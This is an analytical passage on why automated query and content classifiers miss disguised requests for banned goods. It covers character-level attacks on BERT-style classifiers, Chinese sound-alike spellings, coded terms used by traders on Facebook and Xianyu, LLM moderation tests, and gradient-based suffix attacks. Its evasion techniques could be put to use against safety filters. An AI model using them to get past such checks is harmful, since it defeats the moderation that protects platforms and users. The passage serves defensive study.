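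Look-alike and invisible characters caused one of the largest drops in accuracy on record, from 91.8% to 13.1%, in a hate-speech classifier built on ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT. Aggarwal and Vishwakarma published the attack in 2024, and *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists its results. The 13.1% covers all posts, including those the classifier had misjudged before the attack. The attack altered only posts that the classifier had judged correctly, so about 86% of the attempts must have succeeded.

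ALBERT dates from 2019, so the result applies more to that generation of models than to current ones. Models of that age are still in use, partly because they are fast. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) tested RoBERTa, another 2019 model, as a detector of machine-written text. It detected every sample until the researchers replaced letters with look-alikes. Replacing 5% of the characters, or about 14 per text, let 13% of samples through, and replacing 20% let 41% through. Replacing more than 20% made no further difference. Replacing one letter in the query "electric kettle" already changes about 7% of its characters.

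Large language models handle broken-up words much better. In one test, Zhuo and colleagues left the text unchanged but made every character a separate token. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell only from 95.6% to 93.0%, while that of the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, fell from 58.9% to 24.0%. Invisible characters were harder because the model also had to ignore the extra tokens, but DeepSeek-Reasoner still solved 88.5% of the maths problems with an invisible character after every visible one, compared with 94.4% without them. Screening a query is a different task from solving a maths problem, and a marketplace may have to use a model closer in size to Qwen3-0.6B for speed.

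Larger models are also less reliably robust to typos than these results suggest. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) tested 18 open models with realistic keyboard errors. Both large and small models performed noticeably worse, and adding more worked examples to the prompt didn't help.

Chinese characters offer more room for visual tricks, since a writer can split one into its components or swap a component for a similar symbol from another script. *SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on posts altered in these ways. Human readers could identify 99% of the altered characters. The models got 24.3% of their previously correct decisions wrong once the posts were altered. Overall accuracy fell by only 5 percentage points, because some wrong decisions became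 right, but the share of harmful posts missed rose by 6.1 percentage points.

Wang and colleagues also tested the words that made a post harmful separately from the words around them. Altering only the key words turned 22.7% of the models' correct decisions into errors, and altering only the surrounding words did the same to 18.4%. The second figure is surprisingly high, which suggests that odd characters make a model's decisions less stable in general, even when the key words are unaltered. Altering everything raised the share to 31.7%. This is probably the closest case to a search query, which has few surrounding words.

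Warning the models in the prompt that the text might contain disguised characters helped only slightly. For symbols from other scripts, the share of correct decisions that stayed correct after the alteration rose from 76.2% to 77.6%. Showing the models an image of the text helped with some alterations and hurt with others.

### Sound-alike spellings in Chinese

Many Chinese characters share a pronunciation, so a writer can replace a character with another that sounds the same. On a Chinese version of the kettle marketplace, a shopper could type 水湖 (*shuǐhú*, "water lake") instead of 水壶 (*shuǐhú*, "kettle"). *ToxiCloakCN* (2024) attributes the popularity of such replacements to keyword censorship, which has given Chinese internet users long practice at writing and reading them.

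Chinese typos such as 水湖 for 水壶 ("kettle") are harder for a model than a typical English typo. The model splits "ketle" into fragments with little meaning, but 水湖 consists of two ordinary characters, each with its own meaning unrelated to kettles.

Yang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection*, compared eight kinds of alteration on nine large language models. With a Chinese prompt, OpenAI's o3-mini detected 91.8% of toxic posts in their original form and 48.6% after sound-alike replacement. It still detected 92.1% when simplified characters were replaced with their traditional forms, probably because those forms are common enough in its training data.

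Researchers made those replacements automatically. In *Lost in Pronunciation*, Guo, He and colleagues (2025) collected real ones from the Chinese social network RedNote, using 250 offensive posts and 250 harmless ones containing puns or accidental errors. The best model, again o3-mini, caught 54.4% of the offensive posts, and GPT-4o caught 43.6%. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step lowered its recall to 37.2%. In one case, it reasoned carefully but took a disguised insult for a plain remark about a building.

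### Why the search still finds the product

A search for an altered word can still find the product in three ways. The site may correct the spelling before it searches, the search engine may match words that differ by a letter or two, or it may return the listings whose embeddings are closest to the query's.

Embedding search used to handle typos poorly. Zhuang and Zuccon note that BERT-based search was more sensitive to them than older keyword matching, which could still use the correctly spelled words. Some newer models handle them better, but not all do. Li and colleagues misspelled one word per query in the same collection of web searches. The quality of the top ten results fell by about 42% for Contriever, an older BERT-style model, and about 17% for the more recent BGE-M3. It fell by only 6% to 12% for three general-purpose models based on large language models, but by around 27% for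 two others built for complex reasoning.

This tolerance for misspellings helps users evade screening if the marketplace upgrades its search engine but still screens queries with an older model. The new engine would then be more likely than the classifier to interpret "electric ketle" correctly.

Using the same embeddings for the search engine and the classifier would narrow the gap but not close it, because a search engine ranks listings while a classifier compares a score with a fixed threshold. Suppose "electric ketle" has a similarity of 0.6 to kettles, 0.5 to toasters and 0.1 to garden hoses. The search engine still ranks kettles first, but a classifier that only flags queries with a similarity to kettles of at least 0.8 would miss it.

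Sellers can also make tolerant matching unnecessary by using the same misspellings as shoppers. If a listing says "ketle", a shopper who types "ketle" finds it by exact match. A spelling corrector that learns from the site's own searches could make this worse, because it may learn to treat a misspelling that leads to sales as a valid word.

### Classifying before or after correction

A marketplace can classify the shopper's original text, the corrected text, or both. The table shows how this might work on the kettle marketplace if the classifier knows the Dutch word *ketel* and blocks a query when any version it checks looks like a search for a kettle.

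| Query | What the corrector does | Original only | Corrected only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| electric ketle | Changes it to "electric kettle" | Passes | Blocks | Blocks |
| ketel | Wrongly changes it to "kegel" (cone) | Blocks | Passes | Blocks |
| kettler bike | Wrongly changes it to "kettle bike" | Passes | Blocks | Blocks |
| k-e-7-7-l-e | Leaves it alone | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Kettler is a brand of exercise bikes, so blocking the third query is a mistake. Checking both versions catches everything either check would catch, but also produces the false alarms of both.

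Some invented figures show how much is at stake. Suppose the classifier catches 95% of correctly spelled kettle queries and 45% of misspelled ones, and the corrector fixes 70% of the misspellings. Classifying the original text catches 45% of the misspelled queries. Classifying the corrected text catches

0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 45% = 80%.

Checking both the original and corrected text can raise this to at most 83.5%, since the extra check can only help with queries that the corrector fixed but the classifier still misses. Most of the gain on misspellings therefore comes from the corrector. The original text is worth checking mainly because correctors make mistakes, as with *ketel*.

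Checking both the original and the corrected query also causes only a limited increase in false flags. If each check wrongly flags 0.01% of ordinary queries and the two never flag the same one, the combined rate is 0.02%. On the kettle marketplace, with one query in a thousand asking for a kettle and 90% recall, precision would fall from 90% to 82%. In practice the corrector leaves most ordinary queries unchanged, so the two checks usually receive the same text and make the same mistakes. Checking both looks like the better choice for most sites. If the engine searches with the corrected query, the classifier should certainly check that version, because it determines which products the shopper sees.

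A single large model, like the one at JD.com, could both correct and classify queries. Zhai and colleagues included requests disguised with sound-alikes and special symbols in the JD.com model's safety training, but they tested its safety on chatbot requests rather than searches.

### Matching the defence to the weakness

Look-alike and invisible characters are the easiest to deal with. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes normalisation rules that turn decorative and double-width letters into ordinary ones. These rules do not change the Cyrillic "а" because it is a separate letter from the Latin "a", so a site also needs a table of look-alikes, which the Unicode Consortium publishes, and a rule for deleting invisible characters. With these measures, much of the text in the attack that defeated ALBERT would probably have reached the classifier in ordinary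 characters.

*When Claims Evolve* (2025) tested embedding models on reworded versions of false claims and found that a change as simple as capitalisation could markedly worsen performance. This happened in models whose tokenisers distinguish "Apple" from "apple", while models that ignore capitals were hardly affected.

Normalisation can't restore a missing letter. In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) used a separate model to guess the intended words before passing the text to the classifier. One well-chosen character change per sentence cut the accuracy of a BERT classifier for film reviews from 90.3% to 45.8%. Adding the word recogniser raised it to 75%.

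An attacker can still look for misspellings that the recogniser gets wrong. Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Encodings*, therefore grouped words that a typo could turn into one another and gave each group a single code. The classifier receives only the code, so a typo that stays within the group can't affect its decision. Averaged over six language tasks, this kept accuracy at 71.3% against every typo in the family they considered, compared with 35.3% for a typo corrector against a fairly simple attack. But the classifier can no longer tell the words in a group apart. If "kettle" and "nettle" shared a code, the marketplace that bans kettles would have to either block searches for nettle tea or allow searches for kettles.

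Another option is to change how the model represents words. CharacterBERT builds each word's representation from its characters, so "ketle" and "kettle" start out similar. Zhuang and Zuccon found that replacing BERT with CharacterBERT improved searches with typos without harming correctly spelled ones, although a considerable gap between the two remained until they added special training. Good training has to bring a misspelling close to the original and also keep it away from other, similar queries. *Typo-Robust Representation Learning for Dense Retrieval* (2023) does both, which should help a classifier distinguish "ketle" from "kettle descaler".

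Byte-level models read text as bytes, the numbers a computer uses to store it. They need no vocabulary, but they are slower because they process longer sequences. They also help little with look-alikes, because a Latin "e" and a Cyrillic "е" have different bytes, so a site with a byte-level classifier would still need normalisation.

*Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) keeps the ordinary tokeniser but varies how it splits words during training. The model might sometimes receive "kettle" whole and sometimes as "ket" and "tle", and learn that both mean the same thing. This should make it less dependent on any one split, but it doesn't directly teach the model to handle missing letters.

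Even search models trained on misspelled queries may still need a separate spelling checker. Zhuang, Shou and colleagues report that such models did worse on misspelled queries than systems with a checker. Their own method, which also introduces typos during pretraining, closed much of that gap.

Detecting sound-alikes requires information about pronunciation, which neither normalisation nor an English-style corrector provides. *TextShield* (2020), a system that Alibaba helped to develop for Chinese text, first uses a translation model to turn altered text back into its likely original. It then represents each character by its meaning, shape and sound, so that a replacement that changes one of these may still match on another. Guo and colleagues used a simpler method, giving the models each post's pronunciation in pinyin, the standard romanisation of Chinese, alongside the text. GPT-4o's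 recall rose from 43.6% to 50.0%, and its false alarms rose from 6 to 9 of the 250 harmless posts. That is a real improvement for little work, but the model still missed half of the offensive posts.

### When normalisation blocks honest shoppers

Guo and colleagues used pinyin without tones, which turns both 水壶 (*shuǐhú*, "kettle") and 水浒 (*shuǐhǔ*, the short title of the classic novel *Water Margin*) into *shuihu*. If the kettle marketplace classified the pinyin alone, it would block people looking for the book.

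Model numbers cause a similar problem. To catch "k-e-7-7-l-e", the marketplace could delete hyphens and read each 7 as a *t*. But if a shopper searches for a filter for a vacuum cleaner called the KE-77L, the same rule turns the name into "kettl", the spelling corrector adds an *e*, and the site blocks the search. Each step is reasonable by itself. Model numbers are common in shopping searches, and many mix letters, digits and hyphens in the same way as the disguised words the rule is meant to catch.

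Rules for handling look-alike and invisible characters can corrupt ordinary queries in some languages. Converting every Cyrillic letter that resembles a Latin one would garble Russian queries, so a site should do it only in words that mix the two alphabets. Some invisible characters are part of normal spelling in Persian and several Indian languages, and deleting them can change how a word reads.

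A model can also learn to flag unusual writing in general. Yang, Cui and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini on ten altered posts. It then detected 98% of posts with split characters, up from 59%, but it also flagged 31% of harmless posts, up from under 3%. Native speakers who checked its explanations found that it often misread the posts it flagged. At that false alarm rate, the kettle marketplace would block more than 300,000 of every million queries. Wang and colleagues warn against this kind of shortcut because dialect, mixed scripts and playful spelling are not harmful in themselves.

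A marketplace can avoid much of the damage by normalising a copy of the query for the classifier and leaving the original for the search engine. It can also check the original against its catalogue before acting on the copy. For example, "KE-77L" can go through because it matches a vacuum cleaner the site sells, while "K-e-7-7-l-e" matches no product, so the classifier can treat it as "kettle".

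## Synonyms, euphemisms and coded terms

Spelling correctors and normalisation work by restoring a garbled query to its correct form, such as "ketle" to "kettle". A shopper can get around both by using correctly spelled words that don't name the product, such as "hot water jug", because there is no error to repair. Most of the evidence on such wordings comes from adverts, posts and reviews, not from marketplace queries.

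A correctly spelled substitute can also score far lower than a misspelling. In the simplified classifier that adds up a number for each token, "electric ketle" still scored 0.60. Suppose kettle sellers and their customers agree to say "blue scarf" instead. The classifier has learned from thousands of ordinary searches that a scarf is clothing. If "blue" adds nothing and "scarf" subtracts 3, the total falls from its starting value of −1 to −4, which gives a score of 0.02. Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.55 would catch "electric ketle", but no threshold can separate shoppers who type "blue scarf" to find a kettle from those who want a scarf.

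### How much the words still reveal

The table orders four kinds of rewording by how much they reveal about the product, starting with the most revealing.

| Kind | Example | What the classifier would need to know | Who else types it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym | hot water jug | That the phrase can mean a kettle | People who want a jug |
| Description of use | boil water fast | Which products do this | People who want a pan or a camping stove |
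| Euphemism | tea lover's little helper | That the phrase hints at something banned | People who want a tea strainer |
| Coded term | blue scarf | That a group has agreed on this meaning | People who want a scarf |

Understanding synonyms and descriptions of use mostly requires general knowledge. Plenty of English text connects jugs, boiling water and kettles, so a good language model has some evidence of what a phrase like "jug for boiling water" means, even if nobody has labelled it. The model still can't determine with certainty which of several products the shopper wants.

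A euphemism is easier to understand in context. *For sale on Facebook* (2026), an AFP report published by The Straits Times, describes a Thai Facebook account that offered a dead pangolin, one of the world's most trafficked mammals. The seller used a euphemism that could describe many lawful foods. The animal in the photograph had been stripped of its scales, so only people who looked closely could tell what it was. A classifier that received only the phrase would have no basis for linking it to pangolins.

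A coded term depends on an agreement between its users. Nothing in English connects "blue scarf" with kettles, for example. But coded terms don't stay secret forever. If enough people start using "blue scarf" this way, it becomes slang and language models learn it from ordinary text. It is then little different from a synonym, and its users have a good reason to choose another term.

In a 2016 study of Instagram posts about eating disorders, Chancellor and colleagues found that after Instagram restricted searches for certain tags, users moved to variants of those tags, which became more complex over time. Moderators who know the original tag can look for similar spellings, but this method would miss an unrelated code term, such as "blue scarf" used to mean "kettle".

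### Wildlife dealers on Facebook

*How Wildlife Traffickers Are Using Coded Language to Sell Protected Animals* (Postma, 2026) describes an investigation by the research group Bellingcat into nine Facebook groups in and around Jakarta, with more than 70,000 members in total. Facebook bans all trade in animals, but members of one of the most active groups posted more than 200 adverts in a week, 18 of them for vulnerable species.

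In eight of the nine groups, traders wrote prices in short codes of letters and numbers, each standing for a quantity of banknotes. One group's description told members to use codes so that Facebook would not ban the group.

These codes hid the price but not the animal. The adverts carried photographs, and at least one group openly called itself an animal-trading forum. Hiding only the price makes sense if the traders expected a filter to look for signs of a sale, because many people lawfully post pictures of animals and a price shows that the animal is for sale.

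A moderator could have found the groups from their names, photographs or instructions about codes, without decoding any prices. Three of the groups had been on Facebook for at least five years, probably more because of weak enforcement than because the codes worked well. Bellingcat also investigated who ran the groups and traced six profiles to one broker in Jakarta.

### The dispute over Xianyu

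Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace, is a harder case because people selling sexual services on it revealed so little in their listings. In September 2026, a television channel in Hebei province broadcast an undercover investigation of these sales. According to Dahe Daily's report on the broadcast (2026), the reporters searched Xianyu and found the sellers behind listings for ordinary personal services. The sellers moved the conversation to other apps, where the reporters found evidence that the trade involved minors.

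In a statement on 21 September 2026, Xianyu complained that gangs keep inventing coded terms, which stigmatise normal goods and make the trade in sexual services harder to recognise. The company said it had frozen 98,358 accounts since January for steering users towards these services, and had checked more than ten million items, most of which turned out to be normal.

Xianyu traced ten listings that appeared in the coverage. Its daily patrols had removed six before the broadcast. It removed three more afterwards because it suspected the sellers of steering users off the site, although it found nothing sexual in the listings. Xianyu says the reporter had led those sellers to add an account on another app. The tenth seller, who offered anime-style picture editing, is a good example of the stigma Xianyu complains about. Xianyu concluded that journalists had misread a phrase in the description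 and that the seller had broken no rule, but it hid the listing anyway because of the wording.

The reporters could only have found those listings while they were live, so a detection rate of six out of ten is less reassuring than it may sound. Xianyu's customer service had said that automatic review takes 6 to 24 hours. *闲鱼回应涉黄* (National Business Daily, 2026) relays the channel's finding that later spot checks are also automatic and that staff often become involved only when a seller appeals. The commentary *十年，六轮* (Jiexin, 2026) points out that a seller may need only a few hours to move a customer to another app.

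Xianyu's main defence was that its own pages showed no sexual content. The Shanshang team (2026), in *同志，你就是不懂得闲鱼的基本原理*, reply that this is exactly what the sellers want, because a site with nothing improper on it keeps sending them customers. If they are right, a classifier could label every listing correctly and still miss the trade.

On 18 September, Xianyu had announced that it would collect more examples of such listings, extend its list of blocked words and improve its image recognition. Staff would also check more accounts with suspicious names or profile pictures, and more items with unclear descriptions. The staff checks seem the most promising for coded terms, because a reviewer who doesn't know the code can still notice that a listing doesn't make sense. Extending the word list is riskier because, as Jiexin argues, blocking an everyday phrase that some people use as a code also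 removes it for everyone else.

Some reported codes aren't real. Zhu Yao (2026) reports in *警方查实“偷A4纸在闲鱼卖”等一系列事件系谣言* that police found four widely shared stories about Xianyu to be false, three of which claimed to expose hidden meanings in ordinary sales. One was a doctored screenshot about fishing rods. Another was an AI-generated video suggesting that farm produce was a cover for sexual services. According to Xianyu's notice in the Beijing News (2026), users reposted two copies of that video more than 33,000 times. A marketplace that took its block list from social media would have blocked ordinary searches for vegetables.

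### One coded search in 200

Even if a code is real, blocking it can do much more harm than good. Suppose that 1 in 200 searches for "blue scarf" is for a kettle. If the marketplace blocks the phrase, it wrongs 199 shoppers for each one it catches. The general rule is simple: if a share *p* of the searches for a phrase is coded,

shoppers wronged per shopper caught = (1 − *p*) / *p*.

If a marketplace blocks a phrase and one in ten searches for it uses the coded meaning, it blocks nine legitimate searches for each harmful one. If half the searches use the coded meaning, it blocks one legitimate search for each harmful one. Blocking therefore makes sense mainly for phrases that few people would type for a legitimate reason.

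The share can also change quickly. If a newspaper reveals that "blue scarf" means a kettle, curious readers will search for the phrase, so *p* may fall just as the marketplace comes under pressure to block it.

Labels taken from shoppers' clicks don't solve the problem of coded terms. Most people who search for "blue scarf" click on scarves, so a system that infers a query's meaning from clicks would label it as ordinary. That label would be right for 199 of every 200 searches and wrong for the one that uses the phrase as code.

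Extra words in a query can help a classifier recognise a coded term. Suppose a marketplace receives 200,000 searches that mention a blue scarf, and 1,000 of them use the phrase as code for a kettle. A third of the coded searches also give a capacity in litres, but only one in 10,000 of the ordinary searches does. Blocking searches that contain both "blue scarf" and "litre" would catch about 333 coded searches and wrongly block about 20 ordinary ones, a precision of 94%. It would still miss the other 667 coded searches, and shoppers would soon learn to leave out the capacity.

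Codes that are harder to block also tend to make the item harder to find. A common phrase such as "blue scarf", used as code for a kettle, is hard to block, but it also returns hundreds of real scarves that the buyer has to search through. A strange phrase such as "purple moon scarf" would lead straight to the kettle, but the marketplace could block it with little effect on other shoppers because almost nobody else would type it.

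### Why sellers have to share the code

A shopper who types "hot water jug" can find a kettle without the seller's help, because the search engine may match terms with similar meanings. A coded term such as "blue scarf" works only if a seller has used it too, since the engine would otherwise return only scarves. Every successful coded search therefore leads to at least one listing that uses the same code, and that listing usually contains much more for moderators to examine than the query does.

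Suppose a search for "blue scarf" returns 400 listings, two of which are really for kettles. Both kettles are priced at 45 dollars, while most scarves cost between 10 and 30. Price alone is weak evidence, because a cashmere scarf can also cost 45 dollars. If 5% of the 398 genuine listings have similarly unusual prices, a price check flags about 20 of them along with the two kettles. The marketplace could then check the photographs of the flagged listings. If 2% of genuine listings have no recognisable scarf in the picture, regardless of price, then on average fewer than one of the 20 would fail both checks. A person could easily review the listings that do.

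The category can help in the same way. If a seller files a "scarf" under kitchen appliances so interested buyers will notice it, the category contradicts the title. A shipping weight of 1.2 kilograms or a review that mentions tea might also contradict it.

This evidence concerns only the listings. All 200 people who search for "blue scarf" get the same results, so the marketplace can't tell from the two kettles on the page which shopper wanted one. It can remove the two listings without knowing. If it does, the coded search stops working for that shopper, and the other 199 still find their scarves.

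A careful seller can remove most of these clues by using a photograph of a real scarf, charging a normal price and revealing the product only in a private chat. Xianyu's account of the three listings it removed after the broadcast suggests something similar. Without those clues, the marketplace would have to rely on sellers' behaviour, such as writing a vague description, inviting buyers to talk on another app, or selling the same second-hand scarf forty times from a private account.

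How well any of this works depends on how long a code lasts. The Shanshang team quote the head of Xianyu's task force, Du Heng, as saying that codes change almost daily. If people use a code evenly over *d* days and the marketplace takes *k* days to discover it, then even a perfect filter catches at most

(*d* − *k*) / *d*

of its uses. With a delay of three days, that is 90% for a code that lasts 30 days, 25% for one that lasts four, and nothing for one that lasts two.

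Du Heng has an interest in stressing how difficult the job is, and he gave no measurements. Changing codes every day also means that sellers have to rewrite their listings and every buyer has to learn the new term, often through a channel that moderators could join too. Codes that change quickly probably work best for small groups whose members are already in contact, and such groups need a marketplace's search box less.

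### Finding euphemisms from context

Moderators can look for unknown coded terms in longer texts, such as forum posts, where the surrounding words often reveal the meaning. *Self-Supervised Euphemism Detection and Identification for Content Moderation* (Zhu, Gong and colleagues, 2021) introduces a method that needs only a collection of posts and a list of the ordinary names for banned things.

In rough outline, software on the kettle marketplace's forum would collect sentences that contain "kettle" and hide the word. It would discard sentences that give few clues to the missing word, such as "where can I find a good ___?", and keep those that give many, such as "my ___ boils a litre in two minutes". A version of BERT trained further on the forum's posts would then suggest words to fill the gaps. If members have been writing that their scarves boil water, "scarf" should appear among the suggestions,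 and the software would add it to a ranked list of possible euphemisms.

Older methods gave each word a single embedding, based on all its uses. If 199 of every 200 uses of "scarf" refer to clothing, the coded use hardly affects its embedding. BERT gives a word a different embedding in each sentence, so it can distinguish the two meanings.

At best, 40% to 45% of the method's top 20 suggestions were euphemisms on the researchers' reference lists, and some of the others were real euphemisms missing from the lists. The method was 30% to 400% more accurate than earlier ones. It is accurate enough to save moderators a great deal of reading, but not to block words automatically, because more than half of its suggestions may be wrong.

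Zhu and colleagues built a second algorithm that identifies which banned thing a euphemism refers to. A marketplace might need this if it bans some products and restricts others to adults.

### Language models and coded posts

Large language models can judge a post without first building a list of suspicious words. *Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them on 2,000 posts from TikTok and Bluesky. Human annotators had judged that 44.8% of the posts contained coded or indirect language. The share was high because the researchers had looked for likely examples.

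The researchers gave each model the same four worked examples and compared prompts with and without a guide to 11 ways of hiding meaning, including altered spelling, indirect description and giving an ordinary word a new meaning. The recall and false alarm rates in the table are approximate figures derived from the published accuracy, the recall averaged over coded and ordinary posts, and the share of coded posts.

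| Model | Accuracy, without and with guide | Recall, without and with guide | False alarm rate, without and with guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.5%, 84.3% | 60%, 77% | 7%, 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.2%, 83.2% | 72%, 80% | 9%, 14% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 79.8%, 82.8% | 67%, 73% | 10%, 9% |

The guide mainly helped the models catch more coded posts, but two of the three also produced more false alarms. With a narrower guide, based on Chinese-language nicknames for people and places, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell to 76.6%, below its score with no guide. A marketplace that gives its model a guide to only a few kinds of rewording might therefore make it worse at detecting the others.

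Older classifiers did much worse. Firoozfar and colleagues trained two on posts collected with some keywords and tested them on posts collected with others, which reasonably approximates encountering a new coded term. Both classified about 68% of the posts correctly. Labeling every post "not coded" would have been correct 55% of the time, and one method based on word-embedding similarity was correct only 51.5% of the time.

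The trade-off between recall and precision also appears in *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026), which tested language models on coded Chinese reviews. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest recall but lost precision, Qwen2.5-7B had the highest precision, and DeepSeek-V3.2 had the best balance.

Even the best of these error rates would be too high for a search box. If GPT-5.4 with the full guide did as well on queries as on posts, and one in 200 searches for "blue scarf" were coded, it would catch about 77% of the coded searches. It would also wrongly flag about 19 of every 200 searches, so only about 4% of its flags would be correct. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes the model could distinguish coded searches from ordinary ones with identical wording.

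### Trying the methods on three words

These methods have little context to use when a query has no surrounding text. If the fill-in-the-blank method hides "scarf" in the query "blue wool scarf", the remaining "blue wool ___" could just as well end in "hat", "coat" or "blanket". Zhu and colleagues' filter is designed to discard contexts like this. Most shopping queries are shorter than "Why is it so hard to find ___?", one of their examples of an uninformative sentence.

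A large language model has the same difficulty. Defining the concept helps when the wording gives the model something to interpret. *IYKYK* (2025), a study of extremists' private vocabulary, cites earlier work in which language models explained coded antisemitic phrases better if the prompt included a definition. But a definition of coded language doesn't show that "scarf" means kettle in this query. In *IYKYK*, even human experts received examples of a word in use before deciding whether it belonged to a group's vocabulary. If the prompt stated that "scarf" means kettle, the model could flag the query, but it would also flag the other 199.

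Looking at the search results adds information that the query lacks. Zhu and colleagues describe a 2017 system for the Chinese search engine Baidu that inspected a keyword's results to decide whether to block it. They note that its main weakness is that a short, innocent-looking euphemism may return mostly legitimate pages. If a search for "blue scarf" returned two kettles among 400 listings, a system that judged the results as a whole would allow it. A system that looked for individual listings that didn't belong might find the kettles, but this would give it a reason to remove those listings, not to block the search.

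The queries "hot water jug" and "boil water fast" can suggest a kettle through the ordinary meanings of their words. With a coded term, the marketplace has to learn what it refers to from forum posts, listings or reviews before the query arrives. It can then add the term to its query filter if hardly anyone uses the words in their ordinary sense. It could add "purple moon scarf" on this basis, but not "blue scarf", because many shoppers use that phrase literally.

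## What pretraining and model size contribute

In pretraining, a model learns from general text before it learns the marketplace's categories. This is the main reason a classifier trained on queries containing "kettle" can also catch "cordless water boiler" without having seen that query labelled. Pretraining helps a lot with some rewordings and hardly at all with others, and larger models are not reliably more resistant to rewording. The evidence comes from film reviews, chatbot text, web pages and product listings, not marketplace queries.

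### How a label spreads to similar phrases

BERT's pretraining consists largely of filling in missing words. To complete "I boiled the ___ and made tea", the model has to learn which words appear in such sentences, and as a result it gives similar embeddings to phrases used in similar ways. "Kettle" and "water boiler" both occur near "tea" and "litre", so their embeddings are already similar when the marketplace starts fine-tuning the model (training it further on labelled queries).

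A simplified case shows how a label then spreads. Suppose fine-tuning leaves the embeddings alone and adjusts only the final layer, which multiplies an embedding by a list of weights to get a total. Let *e* be the embedding of a labelled query and *e′* that of any other query, both scaled to length 1. To raise the labelled query's total by *d*, training adds *d* × *e* to the weights. The other query's total then changes by

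*d* × sim(*e*, *e′*)

where sim is cosine similarity. If training raises "electric kettle" by 1, "cordless water boiler", with a similarity of 0.8, rises by 0.8 without a label of its own. "Garden hose", with a similarity of 0.1, rises by only 0.1.

Ordinary labels affect similar queries in the same way. Suppose the harmful query "hot water jug" has a similarity of 0.6 to "electric kettle" and 0.7 to "glass water jug". Raising the score for "electric kettle" by 1 adds 0.6 to the harmful query's score, and lowering the score for "glass water jug" by 1 subtracts 0.7, so the harmful query's score falls by 0.1.

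Real fine-tuning moves the embeddings too. *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (2021) tracked them on language tasks such as tagging parts of speech, and found that fine-tuning pushed clusters of examples with different labels farther apart. The wider gap should help the classifier with a new phrase that lands near the kettles but not among them. It probably hurts with a phrase that lands among the jugs, since that phrase moves away from the kettles with them.

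### Ordinary changes in wording

Pretrained models handle ordinary changes in writing style well. Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, trained models on one kind of text and tested them on another, for example training on short reviews by film critics and testing on long ones by the public. When the text changed in a task that involved rating how similar two sentences were, the performance of an LSTM, an older kind of neural network, fell by more than 35%, while that of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT with more pretraining data, rose slightly. In another task, a BERT model trained on telephone conversations was right 81.4% of the time on similar conversations and 82.3% of the time on letters.

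Model size didn't explain the advantage, since larger versions of BERT and ALBERT lost as much performance as smaller ones when the text changed. The amount of training text didn't fully explain it either, because GloVe, an older set of word embeddings, was trained on about 840 billion tokens and BERT on about 3 billion. Hendrycks and colleagues thought the variety of the text and the fill-in-the-blank style of training might each contribute. They also found that distilling a large model into a small one, as search companies often do for speed, can reduce robustness.

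Nobody was trying to fool the model in these tests. The results are therefore much better evidence of how it handles a shopper who calls a kettle a "water boiler" than of how it handles one who keeps looking for a phrase that gets past it.

### Where pretraining gives little help

Misspellings were an early problem for BERT. Kumar, Makhija and Gupta (2020), in *Noisy Text Data*, replaced random characters in film reviews with neighbouring keys on the keyboard. BERT's F1 score fell from 0.93 to 0.79 when they changed 5% of the characters, and to 0.62 at 10%. The training reviews contained as many errors as the test reviews, so the drop didn't happen because the model had never seen typos.

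When a model splits a misspelled word like "ketle" into fragments, they usually have little to do with the word's meaning. Random spelling errors were enough to do damage, but Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues (2020) found in *Adv-BERT* that errors in the most informative words do more damage.

Newer language models read word fragments better, although pretraining alone doesn't seem to be the reason. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) gave models correctly spelled text split into single characters. Models with only pretraining couldn't reply coherently, while versions also trained to follow instructions could. But instruction training did not appear to help with actual typing errors, according to *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*. The two results are compatible because splitting a word, unlike misspelling it, leaves its letters unchanged.

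Pretraining can't help with a new coded term such as "blue scarf", because no text written before sellers adopted the code connects it with kettles.

A classifier can also fail to use what it learned in pretraining. Suppose that 97% of the labelled kettle queries contain the word "kettle". A classifier that checks only for that word catches 97% of them, so training has very few errors left to correct. The classifier may never learn to treat "boil" or "litre" as evidence, even though the embeddings connect both to kettles. If so, it will score very well in testing but miss most rewordings.

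Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) tested for such shortcuts in *UNMASK*. They had a language model propose surface patterns that might correlate with a label, kept those that did, and then edited texts to remove a pattern without changing the correct label. If the prediction shifted, the classifier had been relying on the pattern. On online comments, BERT and RoBERTa classifiers for toxic language both relied on all ten patterns, which included derogatory words and mentions of particular social groups.

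RoBERTa's stronger pretraining reduced its reliance on some unwanted patterns. When deciding whether one sentence follows from another, BERT relied on nine of ten such patterns and RoBERTa on six. Stronger pretraining did not help the toxicity classifiers in the same way. Comments were grouped by the social group they mentioned and whether they were toxic, and on the group classified least accurately, RoBERTa's accuracy was 55.7% and BERT's was 59.0%.

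Retraining only the final layer on examples balanced across the patterns raised both figures to about 72%. The embeddings did not change, so they must already have contained much of the information that the original classifiers did not use. A marketplace could try something similar by labelling more harmful queries without the word "kettle" and more ordinary ones with it, such as "kettle descaler".

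### What a larger model buys

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of size directly. They turned Pythia, a family of open language models, into classifiers with between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters. They attacked each classifier by using the model's gradients to choose ten tokens to add to the end of a text. Their attack success rate counts only texts that the model classified correctly before the attack.

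The effect of model size varied by task. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model but less than 20% of the time against one with about 12 billion parameters. On spam emails, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Size made no difference in a task that involved comparing the lengths of two words. In Qwen2.5, a newer model family, size helped somewhat on film reviews but not on spam.

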